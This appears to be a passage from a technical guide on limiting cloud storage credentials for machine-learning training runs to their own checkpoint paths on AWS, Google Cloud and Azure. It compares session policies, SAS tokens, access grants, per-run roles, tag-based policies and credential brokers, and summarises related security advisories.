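All of these act on the service account, not the token. If the tokens for 200 runs come from one account, blocking r0417's stolen token also blocks the other 199 runs. Google advises waiting at least 60 minutes before re-enabling a disabled account, so that the stolen token expires first. If the token lasts one hour and can reach only one run, the lab may reasonably decide that blocking it would do more harm than letting it expire.

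### Azure's user delegation signature

Azure calls a bucket a container and an object a blob, and keeps containers inside a storage account. A shared access signature (SAS) is a set of parameters that a program adds to the address of a storage request. The parameters describe what the holder may do, and a signature prevents anyone from altering them. Microsoft recommends the user delegation SAS, which depends on an identity in Microsoft Entra ID, the company's identity service.

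Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* describes how to make this kind of token. The lab gives its broker's identity a role that lets it request a user delegation key. The broker requests the key, which is valid for up to seven days, and can then use it to sign any number of tokens without contacting Azure again. This resembles Google's client-side exchange, and the key needs the same protection.

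For r0417's own checkpoints, the main parameters would be:

```
sp=rwdl                   read, write, delete and list
sr=d                      the scope is a directory
sdd=2                     the directory is two levels deep
se=2026-12-05T18:00:00Z   when the token expires
skoid=BROKER_ID           the identity that requested the key
sig=SIGNATURE
```

To produce the signature, the broker writes the permissions, times, identity and other fields in a fixed order, together with the path `/blob/ACCOUNT/lab-checkpoints/runs/r0417`. It then computes a keyed checksum (HMAC-SHA256) of that text with the user delegation key. If a job with a read-only token changes `sp=r` to `sp=rw`, the checksum no longer matches and Azure refuses the request.

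The path is signed but not included in the token, so Azure has to reconstruct it from the address in each request, keeping the number of directories that `sdd` specifies. Azure appears to avoid the missing-slash mistake because it compares whole directory names, so a token for `runs/r041` shouldn't work for `runs/r0417`.

A SAS can cover a container, a directory or a single blob. Directory scope used to require a storage account with a hierarchical namespace, which has real directories. On 30 April 2026, Microsoft announced on its storage blog that it had extended directory scope to ordinary Blob Storage accounts (despindola, 2026, *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*). Before that, a lab using one of those accounts needed either one token for the whole container or a separate token for each blob. With separate tokens, a job that writes 1,024 shards per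 checkpoint would have needed 1,024 tokens every time it saved.

Each SAS covers only one path, so run r0417 needs another token for its base model, with `sp=r` and the path `base/MODEL`. Its code has to use the right token for each request. AWS and Google can put both paths in one credential.

The intersection rule applies on Azure too, so if the lab removes the broker's access to `runs/`, every token the broker has signed for `runs/` stops working.

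Azure can also restrict a SAS to a range of IP addresses to limit the use of a stolen token, but few training jobs could use this restriction because they usually run near their storage. Requests from the same Azure region as the storage account travel over private addresses, and Microsoft warns that they fail if the SAS has an IP restriction.

### Seven days, and revocation for everyone

A user delegation SAS can last for up to seven days, and it stops working when its key expires even if its own expiry time is later. A ten-day run could use two sets of tokens, whereas on Google Cloud it would need about 240 at the default limit. But a thief could use a seven-day token to copy a week of new checkpoints as r0417 saves them. The lab can set a much shorter expiry time, and it has little reason not to if it has a broker anyway.

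The quickest way to cancel a leaked SAS is to revoke the key that signed it. The revocation request in Microsoft's code samples specifies a storage account and has no field for a particular key or token, so the lab can't use it to cut off only r0417. After the revocation, the broker can get a new key and immediately issue new tokens to the other runs, without the hour's wait on Google. For this to work, the training code has to request a new token when Azure refuses the old one, as well as when the old one is about to expire.

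The lab can also remove the broker's role, which affects all the tokens the broker has signed. Azure caches keys and role assignments, so a stolen token may keep working for a while after either change.

Microsoft and Google have each added a way to make a copied token useless on its own. In February 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) announced a preview of a SAS that works only when one named identity also signs in. Google's token service has an option that binds a token to a certificate. Both would help if r0417's token appeared in a log file, but they would help much less against malicious code inside the job, which could probably use the job's identity or certificate too.

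### Signatures made with the account key

Azure has an older kind of SAS that a program signs with the storage account's own key. It looks almost the same but is much harder to control. The account key gives access to everything in the account, and anyone who has it can sign a token for any container. The token isn't tied to an Entra identity, so the lab can't disable it by removing someone's role, and the seven-day maximum doesn't apply. The token in Microsoft's 2023 leak was of this kind.

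According to Microsoft's *Create a service SAS*, if a SAS is signed with the account key and has no stored access policy, the only way to revoke it immediately is to regenerate the key. Every program that uses the old key then fails until someone gives it the new one.

A service SAS, which is an account-key SAS for one storage service, can instead refer to a stored access policy, which is a record on the container. Deleting the policy cancels the tokens that refer to it. But a container can have only five policies, so 200 runs in `lab-checkpoints` can't have one each. If someone later creates a policy with the same name as a deleted one, old tokens that haven't expired become valid again.

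Microsoft recommends turning off account-key authorization. A lab that narrows its tokens on Azure should do this, because otherwise a job that obtains the account key can bypass the limits on its shared access signature.

### The three methods compared

| | AWS session policy | Google boundary | Azure user delegation SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of scope | Any list of actions and object paths | A bucket, with a condition on object names | One container, directory or blob |
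| Credentials r0417 needs | One | One | Two |
| Size limit | 2,048 characters, plus up to 10 managed policies | 10 rules and 2,048 characters | One path per token |
| Readable prefixes in the example | 34, without managed policies | About 17 | 1 |
| Longest life | 12 hours | 1 hour, or 12 if extended | 7 days |
| Early revocation | Prohibit the session by name | Disable the service account or deny it access | Revoke the storage account's delegation keys, or remove the signer's role |

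All three methods can limit a credential to what r0417 needs, and the same software can use all of them. Apache Polaris, an open-source catalogue of data tables, issues a session-policy credential on AWS, a user delegation SAS on Azure and a token with an access boundary on Google Cloud, each limited to the paths the caller may use, according to its *Vended Credentials Reference*.

AWS has the most flexible rules of the three services and is the only one that lets the lab easily cut off r0417 while the other runs continue. The lab does this by adding a deny statement for the session `checkpoint-jobs/r0417` to the bucket policy. On Google Cloud, the lab can get the same result only if r0417's token comes from a service account that no other run uses. On Azure, the lab could give r0417 its own signing identity, then remove that identity's role without affecting the other 199 runs.

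## Standing grants per prefix and separate identities per run

Session policies and access boundaries work only if a program attaches the right limit each time a job needs a new credential. A lab can instead store the limit in its cloud account before the job starts. On AWS, it can grant each identity access to specific prefixes, give each run its own role, or write one policy that fills in the run's ID from a tag on the credential. Google Cloud also supports grants per prefix and a separate identity for each run.

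### Setting up S3 Access Grants

S3 Access Grants is an AWS service that issues credentials based on a stored list of grants. A grant is a standing record that a given identity may read or write a given bucket, prefix or object. AWS's *S3 Access Grants concepts* describes the setup. The lab creates an instance, which holds all its grants for one AWS Region (a geographic area). It then registers a location, which maps a bucket or prefix to a role. Within that location it creates grants, each with a permission level of READ, WRITE or READWRITE.

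The location's role has broad permissions, and the service derives narrow credentials from it. The sample policies in AWS's *Scaling data access with Amazon S3 Access Grants* allow only the service to assume this role, and a condition limits the role's storage permissions to requests made through the lab's own instance.

AWS recommends registering `s3://` as one location, which covers every bucket in the Region. For checkpoints, it would be safer to register `base/` and `runs/` separately and give the `base/` location a role that can only read. Then even a mistaken grant couldn't let a job overwrite a base model. Grants have no separate permission level for deletion, and AWS's sample role groups `s3:DeleteObject` with the write permissions. A lab that deletes old checkpoints with a lifecycle rule can leave `s3:DeleteObject` out of the role for `runs/`.

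Suppose r0417's job runs under its own role, `run-r0417`. If the lab has registered the `s3://` location, this command creates the grant for the run's own checkpoints:

```
aws s3control create-access-grant \
  --account-id 111122223333 \
  --access-grants-location-id default \
  --access-grants-location-configuration \
      S3SubPrefix="lab-checkpoints/runs/r0417/*" \
  --permission READWRITE \
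  --grantee GranteeType=IAM,GranteeIdentifier=arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/run-r0417
```

A second grant gives the same role READ access to `lab-checkpoints/base/MODEL/*`. The role needs no storage permissions of its own. Its policy allows only `s3:GetDataAccess`, the call that requests a credential.

### From r0417's request to its credential

The job asks for access to its checkpoints like this:

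```
aws s3control get-data-access \
  --account-id 111122223333 \
  --target "s3://lab-checkpoints/runs/r0417/*" \
  --permission READWRITE \
  --duration-seconds 43200
```

S3 Access Grants searches for a grant that covers the target path and permission level for an identity in the request. Here it finds the READWRITE grant for `run-r0417`. If the job had requested write access under `base/MODEL/`, the service would have found only a READ grant and denied the request.

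The service then assumes the location's role through AssumeRole and limits the new session to the grant's path. It returns the matching grant's path and a temporary credential, which the job uses to make ordinary S3 requests. AWS advises applications to reuse a credential until it expires instead of requesting one for each object, which matters for a job that writes a thousand shards at a time.

According to AWS's *Request access to Amazon S3 data through S3 Access Grants*, a credential lasts one hour by default, but the requester can choose a duration from 15 minutes to 12 hours, as with an ordinary role session.

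The run needs a separate credential for its base model, because each response covers one grant. This is a nuisance for the training code, as it is on Azure, but it lets the lab limit how long the job can read the base model. The job can load the model with a 15-minute credential, and the lab can delete the READ grant once r0417 has saved its first checkpoint. An intruder who gets into the job on day five then can't get a credential for the base model. A launcher that uses session policies could set the same kind of limit by dropping the base path from later renewals. But the benefit is small for a fine-tuning run, because its checkpoints are modified copies of the same model.

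### Default and Minimal

When a job requests access to less than its grant covers, the `privilege` parameter determines how much the credential covers. With `Default`, which applies if the caller omits the parameter, the credential covers the whole matching grant. With `Minimal`, it covers only the requested path.

Suppose an evaluation job's role has a READ grant for `runs/*`, and the job needs one checkpoint of r0417:

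| Requested path | Privilege | What the credential can read |
|---|---|---|
| `runs/r0417/step-8000/*` | Default | Every run's checkpoints |
| `runs/r0417/step-8000/*` | Minimal | That checkpoint |
| `runs/r0417/step-8000/` | Minimal | Only an object with exactly that name, which probably doesn't exist |
| `runs/r0417/step-8000/__0_0.distcp` | Minimal | That shard |

For a single object, as in the last row, the caller must also set `targetType` to `Object`.

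The first row is the most dangerous because the request looks narrow and the job runs without errors. Leaving out the asterisk, as in the third row, causes an error as soon as the job tries to read a shard. Leaving out the slash is again a worse mistake than leaving out the asterisk, and the sample requests in AWS's guide leave it out, with the path `prefixA*`.

`Minimal` limits what a thief can do with a leaked credential. But the caller chooses the privilege setting, so malicious code inside the job can call GetDataAccess again with `Default`. If the job makes its own requests, the grant itself has to be narrow.

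Alternatively, the launcher can hold one wide grant for `runs/*`, request `runs/r0417/*` with `Minimal`, and pass the resulting credential to the job. The lab then needs no grants for individual runs, and the job needs no permission to call GetDataAccess. But this approach has the same weakness as session policies. If the launcher omits `Minimal` at one renewal, r0417 can read and write every run until that credential expires.

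### Competing grants, log entries and quotas

More than one grant can match a request, especially if jobs run under researchers' identities from a company directory. According to AWS's *GetDataAccess*, the service uses the grant that most closely matches the requested path. If two match equally closely, it uses a grant to a user first, then one to a group, then one to an attribute (a property of a user who signs in through another identity system), and then one to an IAM role. If r0417's researcher belongs to a group with access to `runs/*`, a request for r0417's latest checkpoint still uses the narrower grant for `runs/r0417/*`.

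A long job that runs under a person's identity could lose access to its checkpoints if that person leaves the company during the run. In some directory configurations, S3 Access Grants looks up the user at each request and refuses the request if it can't find them, even if the job's role has a grant of its own.

The caller can also write up to 2,048 characters in the `auditContext` field, such as `run=r0417 purpose=resume`, and this text appears in CloudTrail. It helps an engineer trace ordinary activity, but it is weak evidence in an investigation because a compromised job can write any run's name there.

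AWS's *S3 Access Grants limitations* lists quotas of one instance per Region in each account, 1,000 locations and 100,000 grants, which AWS will raise on request. The lab's 200 runs need 400 grants, which fits within these quotas. For small setups, though, AWS recommends ordinary policies. It suggests S3 Access Grants when policies would exceed their character limit, access follows directory groups, or many users need many overlapping sets of data.

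S3 Access Grants doesn't separate jobs that share a role. If all 200 jobs run under `checkpoint-jobs` and request their own credentials, a grant to that role for `runs/r0417/*` applies to all of them. To separate them, the lab has to let the launcher make the requests or give each run its own identity. With separate identities, the lab often doesn't need S3 Access Grants, because it can give the permissions directly to each identity.

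### A role for each run

A per-run identity is a role or service account that belongs to one training run. On AWS, the launcher creates the role `run-r0417`, attaches a policy, starts the job under the role, and deletes the role when the run ends. The session policy for r0417 works unchanged as this role's policy. Because the role isn't a restricted session of a broader one, AWS can renew the job's credential automatically without accidentally giving the job more access.

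A role can also hold more paths than a session policy. Policies embedded in a role can total 10,240 characters, not counting white space. A job that compares all 200 runs and writes only to its own prefix needs a policy of about 9,400 characters, so its role can list every run by name.

The quota on roles is more likely to cause trouble. An AWS account can have 1,000 roles by default. AWS (2026) raised the maximum from 5,000 to 10,000 in May 2026, and it approves requests up to the maximum automatically within a few minutes. Two hundred active runs fit easily, but roles left over from finished runs also count. If runs last ten days on average, the lab starts 20 a day, and without cleanup it would reach the default quota in 50 days, or sooner if the account has other roles. Short evaluation jobs would fill the quota much faster.

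On Kubernetes, each run also needs its own service account and Pod Identity association to connect its pods to its role. A lab can therefore reach the limit of 5,000 associations per EKS cluster before it reaches the limit on roles, though a lab with several clusters gets 5,000 in each. AWS introduced session policies on EKS partly because customers who created a role for every variation in permissions were reaching the role quota, then 5,000.

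A launcher that creates roles is also a more attractive target than one that only requests credentials. If it can attach any policy to a new role and then use the role, it effectively has administrator access to the account. The lab can prevent this by requiring every role the launcher creates to have a permissions boundary, which is AWS's cap on what a role may do. The boundary can limit access to `lab-checkpoints` and block writes under `base/`.

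In return, the bucket policy, the logs and any alerts can all refer to `run-r0417` by name.

### What a forgotten identity leaves behind

If the lab forgets to delete `run-r0417`, the role can still read the base model and read, write and delete the run's checkpoints. The job's last credential expires within hours, but anyone the trust policy allows can get a new one. On EKS, that may include anyone who can start a pod under the run's old service account. A year later, it is hard to be sure that nobody can use the role.

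The lab also needs to delete old grants. A grant identifies a role by its ARN, which includes the role's name, so a leftover grant could give a new run access to an old run's checkpoints if the lab reuses the run ID. The simplest precaution is never to reuse an ID.

On Google Cloud, deleting the identity leaves its permissions in place. According to Google documentation quoted by Dahiya (2019) in a Red Hat bug report, the service account's entry stays in the bucket's policy with the prefix `deleted:` and a unique ID. If someone restores the account, it regains the role. Google Cloud's *Delete and undelete service accounts* gives a 30-day limit for restoring an account, after which Google removes it permanently.

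Software that creates identities automatically doesn't always remove them. In a thread on HashiCorp's forum, *What happens when we delete the gcp roleset in vault?*, a user of its Vault software describes deleting a roleset, the configuration from which Vault had created a Google service account. Vault reported success, but the service account remained. This is one user's report, and a fault in that installation may have been the cause, but a lab can easily check for the same problem by comparing its list of identities with its list of active runs.

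An expiry date in the permission limits the damage when cleanup fails. Google Cloud accepts a condition such as `request.time < timestamp('2026-12-20T00:00:00Z')`, and AWS policies can also compare the current time with a date. The lab should set the date well after the expected end of the run, so that a run that is a few days late can still save its work.

### Bindings and managed folders on Google Cloud

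If each run has its own Google Cloud service account, the lab can use a conditional binding to give that account access to a prefix. A binding is an entry in a bucket's access policy that gives a role to one or more principals, and a condition can limit it to certain objects. For r0417, the binding would use the Storage Object User role and the same `resource.name` test as the access boundary. A second binding would give the account read access to `base/MODEL/`.

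Listing is a problem here too, because Google Cloud can't limit it with a condition on `resource.name`. The lab can give r0417 an unconditional custom role that contains only the permission to list objects, but the run can then see the name of every object in `lab-checkpoints`.

Each bucket has one access policy, which Google Cloud limits to 1,500 principals, counting a principal again each time it appears. With three bindings per run, including one for listing, 200 runs use 600 of the 1,500. Google warns that the limit may be lower for a policy with conditions. Expired bindings stay in the policy until someone removes them. The quota on service accounts varies by project, so the lab has to look up its own in the Google Cloud console.

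Each of the 200 runs also requires a change to that policy when it starts and another when it finishes. To add a binding, a program reads the whole policy, changes it and writes it back. According to a comment in the sample code of Google Cloud's *Set and manage IAM policies on buckets*, the write fails if someone else has changed the policy in the meantime. A launcher that starts many runs at once therefore has to retry failed writes.

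Managed folders, which are prefixes with their own access policies, avoid most of these difficulties. The lab can create one called `runs/r0417/`, even if objects with that prefix already exist, and give r0417's service account the Storage Object User role on it. The run should then be able to list its own checkpoints without seeing the rest of the bucket. Starting r0417 changes only the policies of its own folder and `base/MODEL/`. Google Cloud also requires the folder's name to end in a slash, which prevents the `r041` mistake.

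Permissions on a managed folder add to those on the bucket, so granting a folder to a service account that can already read all of `lab-checkpoints` doesn't change its access. The lab has to remove the broad access first. When the run ends, its folder still holds checkpoints, and by default Google Cloud doesn't allow a managed folder containing objects to be deleted. The lab can override this, or keep the folder and remove the run's service account from its policy.

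### One role with the run's ID in a tag

AWS lets a policy insert the value of a session tag into a path. The lab can keep its shared role, `checkpoint-jobs`, and replace the role's policy with this one:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/base/${aws:PrincipalTag/base-model}/*"
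    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "s3:GetObject",
        "s3:PutObject",
        "s3:AbortMultipartUpload",
        "s3:DeleteObject"
      ],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints/runs/${aws:PrincipalTag/run-id}/*"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::lab-checkpoints",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "runs/${aws:PrincipalTag/run-id}/*" }
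      }
    }
  ]
}
```

If the lab encrypts its checkpoints with its own key, it adds the usual statement for the key.

When the launcher assumes the role for r0417, it passes the tags `run-id` = `r0417` and `base-model` = `MODEL`. AWS substitutes these values into the policy for each request the job makes, so the second statement applies to `runs/r0417/*`. The policy is the same length for 200 runs as for one, and the lab doesn't have to create anything at launch or delete anything when the run ends.

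Forgetting to set the limit is also much less dangerous than with a session policy. If the launcher passes no tags, AWS has no value to insert into the paths, so they match nothing and the job fails at its first read. The lab shouldn't attach a `run-id` tag to the role, because AWS would use that value whenever the launcher didn't pass one.

The closing slash also protects against an empty `run-id`, which AWS's *Tag* allows. With the slash, an empty value produces `runs//*`, which matches none of the lab's checkpoints, instead of `runs/*`, which matches all of them. AWS doesn't allow asterisks in tag values, but it does allow slashes, so an evaluation job could have the `run-id` `r0417/step-8000` and reach only that checkpoint. The fixed `runs/` in the policy is important too, because if the path began with the tag, a value of `runs` would open every run.

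Each tag has a single value, so this method is awkward for a job that compares many runs. The policy would need a separate tag and path for each run, and AWS allows at most 50 tags.

### Who sets the tag

The role's policy permits access to any run, and the tag determines which one. Anyone who can assume `checkpoint-jobs` and choose the tag can therefore reach any run in the bucket. If r0417's job could do this, it could request a new credential with `run-id` set to `r0388`. Its existing tag wouldn't prevent that, because in AWS a new session tag overrides an existing one with the same name.

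AWS has a separate permission for passing tags, `sts:TagSession`, and the role's trust policy can restrict it. This statement gives it only to the launcher and requires a plausible run ID:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/launcher" },
  "Action": ["sts:AssumeRole", "sts:TagSession"],
  "Condition": {
    "StringLike": { "aws:RequestTag/run-id": "r????" }
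  }
}
```

Each question mark stands for one character, so AWS refuses the call if the tag is missing, empty or just `r`. This means a typo in the launcher's code shows up at launch. The condition can't check that the launcher chose the right run, so the launcher has to identify the job correctly. An evaluation job whose tag includes a step number would need a looser pattern.

An identity provider can also set the tags. A trusted system, such as the lab's job scheduler, gives r0417 a signed token that contains its tags, and the job exchanges the token for an AWS credential. The job can't change the tags without invalidating the signature, so whoever runs the system that signs the tokens controls what the credential can reach.

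AWS's *Use attribute-based access control (ABAC) for multi-tenancy training* describes a version of this method for its managed training service. One role serves the training jobs of many customers, and the storage paths include a tag called `tenant-id`. The program that creates a job first assumes a job creation role with the tag, and a setting described in AWS's *SessionChainingConfig* passes the tag to the training job's role. This separates the jobs from one another, but anyone who can assume the creation role with a tag of their choice can start a job for any customer. The sample policy also lets each customer's job list the contents of every bucket, including the names of other customers' files. A lab that adapts the policy should add a condition on the prefix.

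On EKS, AWS provides a standard set of tags only if the lab doesn't use a session policy, and the lab can't add its own. One of the standard tags is the name of the Kubernetes service account. If r0417's pods use a service account called `r0417`, the policy can use the path `runs/${aws:PrincipalTag/kubernetes-service-account}/*`. Each run still needs a service account and an association, but all 200 can share one role. There is no tag for the base model, so the lab would probably have to let every run read all of `base/`, or group the runs by base model in separate namespaces and use the namespace tag.

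### Many short runs and a few long ones

A shared role with session tags suits many short runs on AWS. A ten-minute evaluation hardly justifies creating an identity, waiting for it to take effect and deleting it afterwards, and at thousands of jobs a day even a small failure rate in cleanup would leave many unused identities. On Google Cloud, a broker that issues tokens with access boundaries also avoids creating a service account for each run. S3 Access Grants fits better when the same people or services need access to changing sets of runs over months, for example when an evaluation team reads its colleagues' finished runs.

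When a lab has only a few runs that each last weeks, a separate role or service account for each run is worth the setup. Each job can renew its credentials for the whole run without depending on a launcher, and the lab can revoke one run's access without affecting the others. The list of identities is also short enough for a person to check.

A long run with especially valuable checkpoints could also have its own bucket, so that only the base model needs prefix rules. AWS allows 10,000 buckets per account by default and now supports access rules based on bucket tags, so the lab doesn't have to edit a policy for each bucket. Google Cloud's *Quotas & limits* lists a limit of about one bucket creation or deletion every two seconds per project, which is far more than a few long runs need.

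## Services that issue a narrow credential on request

Hundreds of short jobs are too many for anyone to write a separate credential for each by hand, so a program has to issue them. Companies that manage large data tables already run such programs. Like a checkpoint, a table in cloud storage consists of many files under a shared prefix, which a program on another machine reads directly from the bucket. For a table, that reader is usually a query engine, such as Apache Spark or Trino. A catalogue records where each table's files are and who may use them.

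Unity Catalog is an open-source catalogue that the data company Databricks started. The announcement of version 0.2 (Unity Catalog, 2024) calls it an "antipattern" to give a whole Spark application one set of credentials that covers every table. With that version, Spark could automatically get a separate credential for each table.

### From a table's name to a credential

The industry calls this "credential vending". Apache Polaris documents how it works for a table on AWS:

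1. The engine asks Polaris to load a table by name, with a header that requests temporary credentials.
2. Polaris checks what the caller may do with the table.
3. Polaris calls AssumeRole with a session policy that allows only those operations, and only on the table's own paths.
4. Polaris returns the temporary credential, its expiry time and an address for renewals, along with the table's details.
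5. The engine uses the credential to read or write the files in S3. The data doesn't pass through Polaris.
6. Before the credential expires, the engine calls the renewal address for a new one.

Other catalogues follow nearly the same steps. The one described in Google Cloud's *Credential vending overview* gives a read-only token to a query that doesn't need to write. According to Databricks' *Generate Temporary Table Credential*, the caller of its managed Unity Catalog chooses between read and read-write access. Databricks blocks credential requests from outside programs by default. To allow them, an administrator has to enable external access, and the catalogue's owner has to grant the caller a special privilege.

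A catalogue can also issue credentials that aren't narrow. *Gravitino credential vending*, the guide for the open-source catalogue Apache Gravitino, lists several types. One is limited to a table's paths and lasts an hour by default. Another has all the permissions of the underlying AWS role, and a third is a permanent access key. If an administrator picks the wrong type, the service gives the broad credential to anyone allowed to use it.

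Renewal matters most for long queries. Snowflake (2025), an article by a company that sells a query engine, gives the example of a 10-hour query whose tokens expire after 30 minutes, so it needs at least 20 of them in sequence. Snowflake's engine tracks the expiry time and requests each new token in advance, so the query's author doesn't have to.

### Credentials for files and models

Databricks has extended the method to volumes, which are folders that can hold any type of file and so are the closest match to a run's checkpoint folder. Databricks' *Generate a temporary path credential* lists the call for volumes as a public preview, while the calls for tables and external storage paths are generally available. In a Databricks Community tutorial, the data-processing library Daft requests the credential for a volume of images in the background, so the user's code doesn't handle it. A lab that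 uses Databricks could probably create a volume for each run and request a credential limited to that volume.

MLflow, an open-source program that records training runs and stores the models they produce, has two calls that request credentials for a model's files, one for uploading and one for downloading. MLflow's *Class DatabricksArtifacts.LoggedModelArtifactCredential* describes the response to these calls. Each request contains the ID of one model, and the credentials work only for that model's files. An evaluation job can therefore be allowed to download a model but not alter it.

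MLflow also lists a call that returns a presigned address for one part of a large upload. A presigned address is a web address containing a signature that lets the holder make one particular request without a credential. This is even narrower than access to a prefix, but as with Azure's single-blob tokens, a job would need at least one address for every shard.

The open-source Unity Catalog has a similar call for models. PyPI's *Unity Catalog API*, the documentation for an early Python client, includes a request for temporary credentials to read and write the files of one model version. The catalogue also assigns the storage path, which in an example from Unity Catalog contains a random ID for the model and another for the version. Random IDs of equal length avoid the `r041` problem because one can't be the beginning of another.

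But users normally register a model after training it. r0417 could use this call to load a registered base model, but it also has to save checkpoints for days before there is a finished model to register. The lab could create a model version at launch and save every checkpoint into it, though the call wasn't meant for that.

### How a training run differs from a query

The catalogues are good evidence that a service can issue path-limited credentials on all three major clouds and that programs can renew them during long-running work, but weaker evidence that training jobs can use the same approach without trouble.

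Query engines are finished products, and their developers have already written the code that requests and renews credentials. A researcher may change r0417's training code every day, and some of that code may use a storage library that reads its credential only at startup. The run would then work for an hour and fail at the next save.

Iceberg, the table format that Apache Polaris supports, has a standard protocol for requesting and renewing credentials. Its clients still differ in the name they expect for an Azure token, so Polaris returns the same token in three forms. Checkpoint libraries seem to have no shared protocol, so the lab would have to write its own.

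Training code also has more direct access to the credential. A person who queries Snowflake normally never handles the storage token, but in r0417 the researcher's code and every package it imports can copy the token. A narrow credential is therefore more useful in a training job, but also more likely to leak.

Most of the evidence comes from the vendors' documentation, which shows that the feature exists but not how many customers turn it on or whether they have lost less data as a result. A large training job can also start thousands of processes at once, which puts a different load on the service than a single query does.

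### A broker for run r0417

A credential broker for `lab-checkpoints` would follow the catalogue's steps, with a run in place of a table.

The run first has to prove its identity. Kubernetes can give each pod a short-lived signed token that identifies its service account, or the lab's job scheduler can sign a token that contains the run ID. r0417 sends this token to the broker, which checks the signature and the expiry time. The broker has to take the run ID from the signed token and ignore any ID elsewhere in the request. Otherwise r0417 could get r0388's credential by changing the ID in its request.

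This also means the 200 runs can't share one login to the broker. According to Databricks' *Unity Catalog credential vending for external system access*, the credentials an outside program receives inherit the privileges of the account used to set up the connection. If every job connects through the same account, any job can request a credential for any table that account may use, even if each credential covers only one table.

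The broker then looks up which checkpoints the run may use. The scheduler could create a record like this when it starts the run:

```json
{
  "run": "r0417",
  "status": "active",
  "read": ["base/MODEL/", "runs/r0417/"],
  "write": ["runs/r0417/"],
  "ends": "2026-12-20T00:00:00Z"
}
```

The scheduler has to check that the researcher may use `MODEL` before it adds the path. Without that check, anyone could get read access to any base model by starting a run and claiming it needs that model, and the credential would look properly narrow.

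On AWS, the broker fills in the session policy for r0417 from the record, calls AssumeRole and returns the credential with its expiry time. On Google Cloud it would fill in an access boundary, and on Azure it would sign two tokens.

The run should request a new credential well before the old one expires. If the broker runs under an AWS role, as it normally would, the credentials it issues last at most an hour. A run that renews an hour-long credential after 30 minutes can tolerate a 30-minute outage of the broker. During a longer outage, r0417 can keep training, because it needs storage only when it saves or loads a file. If its code retries a failed save instead of exiting, the run loses no progress unless a machine fails before the save succeeds.

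If the researcher later wants to compare r0417 with r0388, an authorized person adds `runs/r0388/` to the read list, and the next credential includes it. This takes longer than using a shared role, but it doesn't require a new role or a change to the bucket's policy.

When the run ends, the scheduler changes its status to `finished` and the broker refuses further renewals. The last credential stops working within an hour. If the scheduler fails to update the status, the broker still refuses renewals after the run's end date.

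### Keeping the broad credential away from the job

A narrow credential doesn't change the broad one the broker derived it from. If r0417 can get the broad credential some other way, the narrow one protects nothing, however carefully the lab wrote its policy. Every method of downscoping therefore depends on keeping the broad credential out of the job's reach.

There are several places where a job might find the broad credential:

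| How the job could get it | How the lab can prevent it |
|---|---|
| It assumes `checkpoint-jobs` itself | Let only the broker assume the role |
| It asks the machine's metadata service | Give the machine's role no access to the bucket, and block the job from the service |
| It reads the broker's memory or files | Run the broker on separate machines |
| It finds a permanent key in a configuration file or container image | Delete permanent keys |
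| It narrows its own token, as in Google's sample code | Do the exchange in the broker |
| It finds the Azure account key | Turn off account-key authorization |

A job can also use the broad credential by accident. If its storage library doesn't find the narrow credential, the library may fall back on the machine's default one. The run works normally, and nobody notices that it has access to everything.

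To check whether a job has any other access to `lab-checkpoints`, the lab can start it without its narrow credential and try to read a file there. The read should fail. If it succeeds, AWS's GetCallerIdentity call returns the name of the role or user the job is using.

The storage software must also enforce the limit. MinIO, which a lab can run on its own machines in place of S3, supports session policies too. NVD's *CVE-2025-62506 Detail*, an entry in NIST's catalogue of software flaws, describes a case in which MinIO failed to enforce them. The holder of a restricted credential could create a new one with all the permissions of the parent account, and then read, change or delete files outside the intended limits. The developers fixed this in a release of 15 October 2025. On an older version, r0417 could have bypassed its session policy even if the lab had set up everything else correctly.

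### Flaws in Polaris and Trino

The software that issues credentials can also make them too broad. Apache Polaris published six security advisories in 2026, all of which concern storage locations or credentials. Each flaw required a logged-in user who could create, register or change tables:

| Advisory | What the user could do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42809 | Get credentials for any location that the catalogue's role could reach, including whole buckets | 1.4.1 |
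| CVE-2026-42810 | Read, write and delete other tables' files on S3 | 1.4.1 |
| CVE-2026-42811 | Read, write and delete files throughout a Google Cloud bucket | 1.4.1 |
| CVE-2026-42812 | Make Polaris write to an unchecked location, and in some configurations get credentials for it | 1.4.1 |
| CVE-2026-64640 | Learn limited information from a file outside the allowed locations | After 1.6.0 |
| CVE-2026-97395 | Redirect the catalogue's own storage requests, with their authentication data, to another server | 1.8.0 |

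Testers confirmed the second of these on real AWS storage and the third on real Google Cloud storage. In one AWS test, the user had no permission to use one table, and Polaris refused direct requests for it. But the credential Polaris issued for a different table still let the user read, create and delete files in the forbidden table.

In the first four cases, the user could influence a name or location that Polaris used to decide what to allow. A catalogue has to accept such input because its users create and name tables. The lab's broker can avoid most of it if the scheduler assigns every run ID in a fixed format and the broker builds the paths from its own records. A request from r0417 then needs to contain only its signed token.

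The last flaw in the table did less damage than it might have because the credentials Polaris used for its own requests were already limited to one operation. The lab's broker could use credentials with the same limit whenever it has to read or write a file itself.

A credential with the right limits can still leak from the program that receives it. Trino keeps data about each query to help with performance problems. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-34214* reports that users with write access could find storage credentials in the data for their own queries. OSV's *CVE-2026-34214* (2026) rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10 and lists versions from 439 up to, but not including, 480 as affected.

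Trino exposed both permanent keys and temporary credentials from a catalogue, and the advisory treats all of them as compromised. A company with a permanent key had to replace it, and until then anyone who had copied the key could use it. The temporary credentials would expire on their own, though a user could already have copied data with them. Training jobs can leak credentials in similar places, such as debug logs, crash reports and records of a job's environment variables.

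### One service with access to everything

These flaws support an objection to using a broker. It puts access to every checkpoint in one place, so an intruder who takes it over gets everything the broker can reach. Google requires its catalogue's service account to have read and write access to all the buckets the catalogue serves. Databricks also says that Unity Catalog keeps the permanent access to storage.

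But a lab with a shared role already has that problem in 200 jobs, each running code that changes often and uses many outside packages. A broker is one small program that changes rarely and needs few packages, and the lab can run it on machines that researchers can't log in to. Apache Polaris' *CVE-2026-42809* describes about the worst flaw an issuing service can have, which let any user who could create a table get credentials for everything the catalogue's role could reach. The lab's shared role gives every job that much access all the time.

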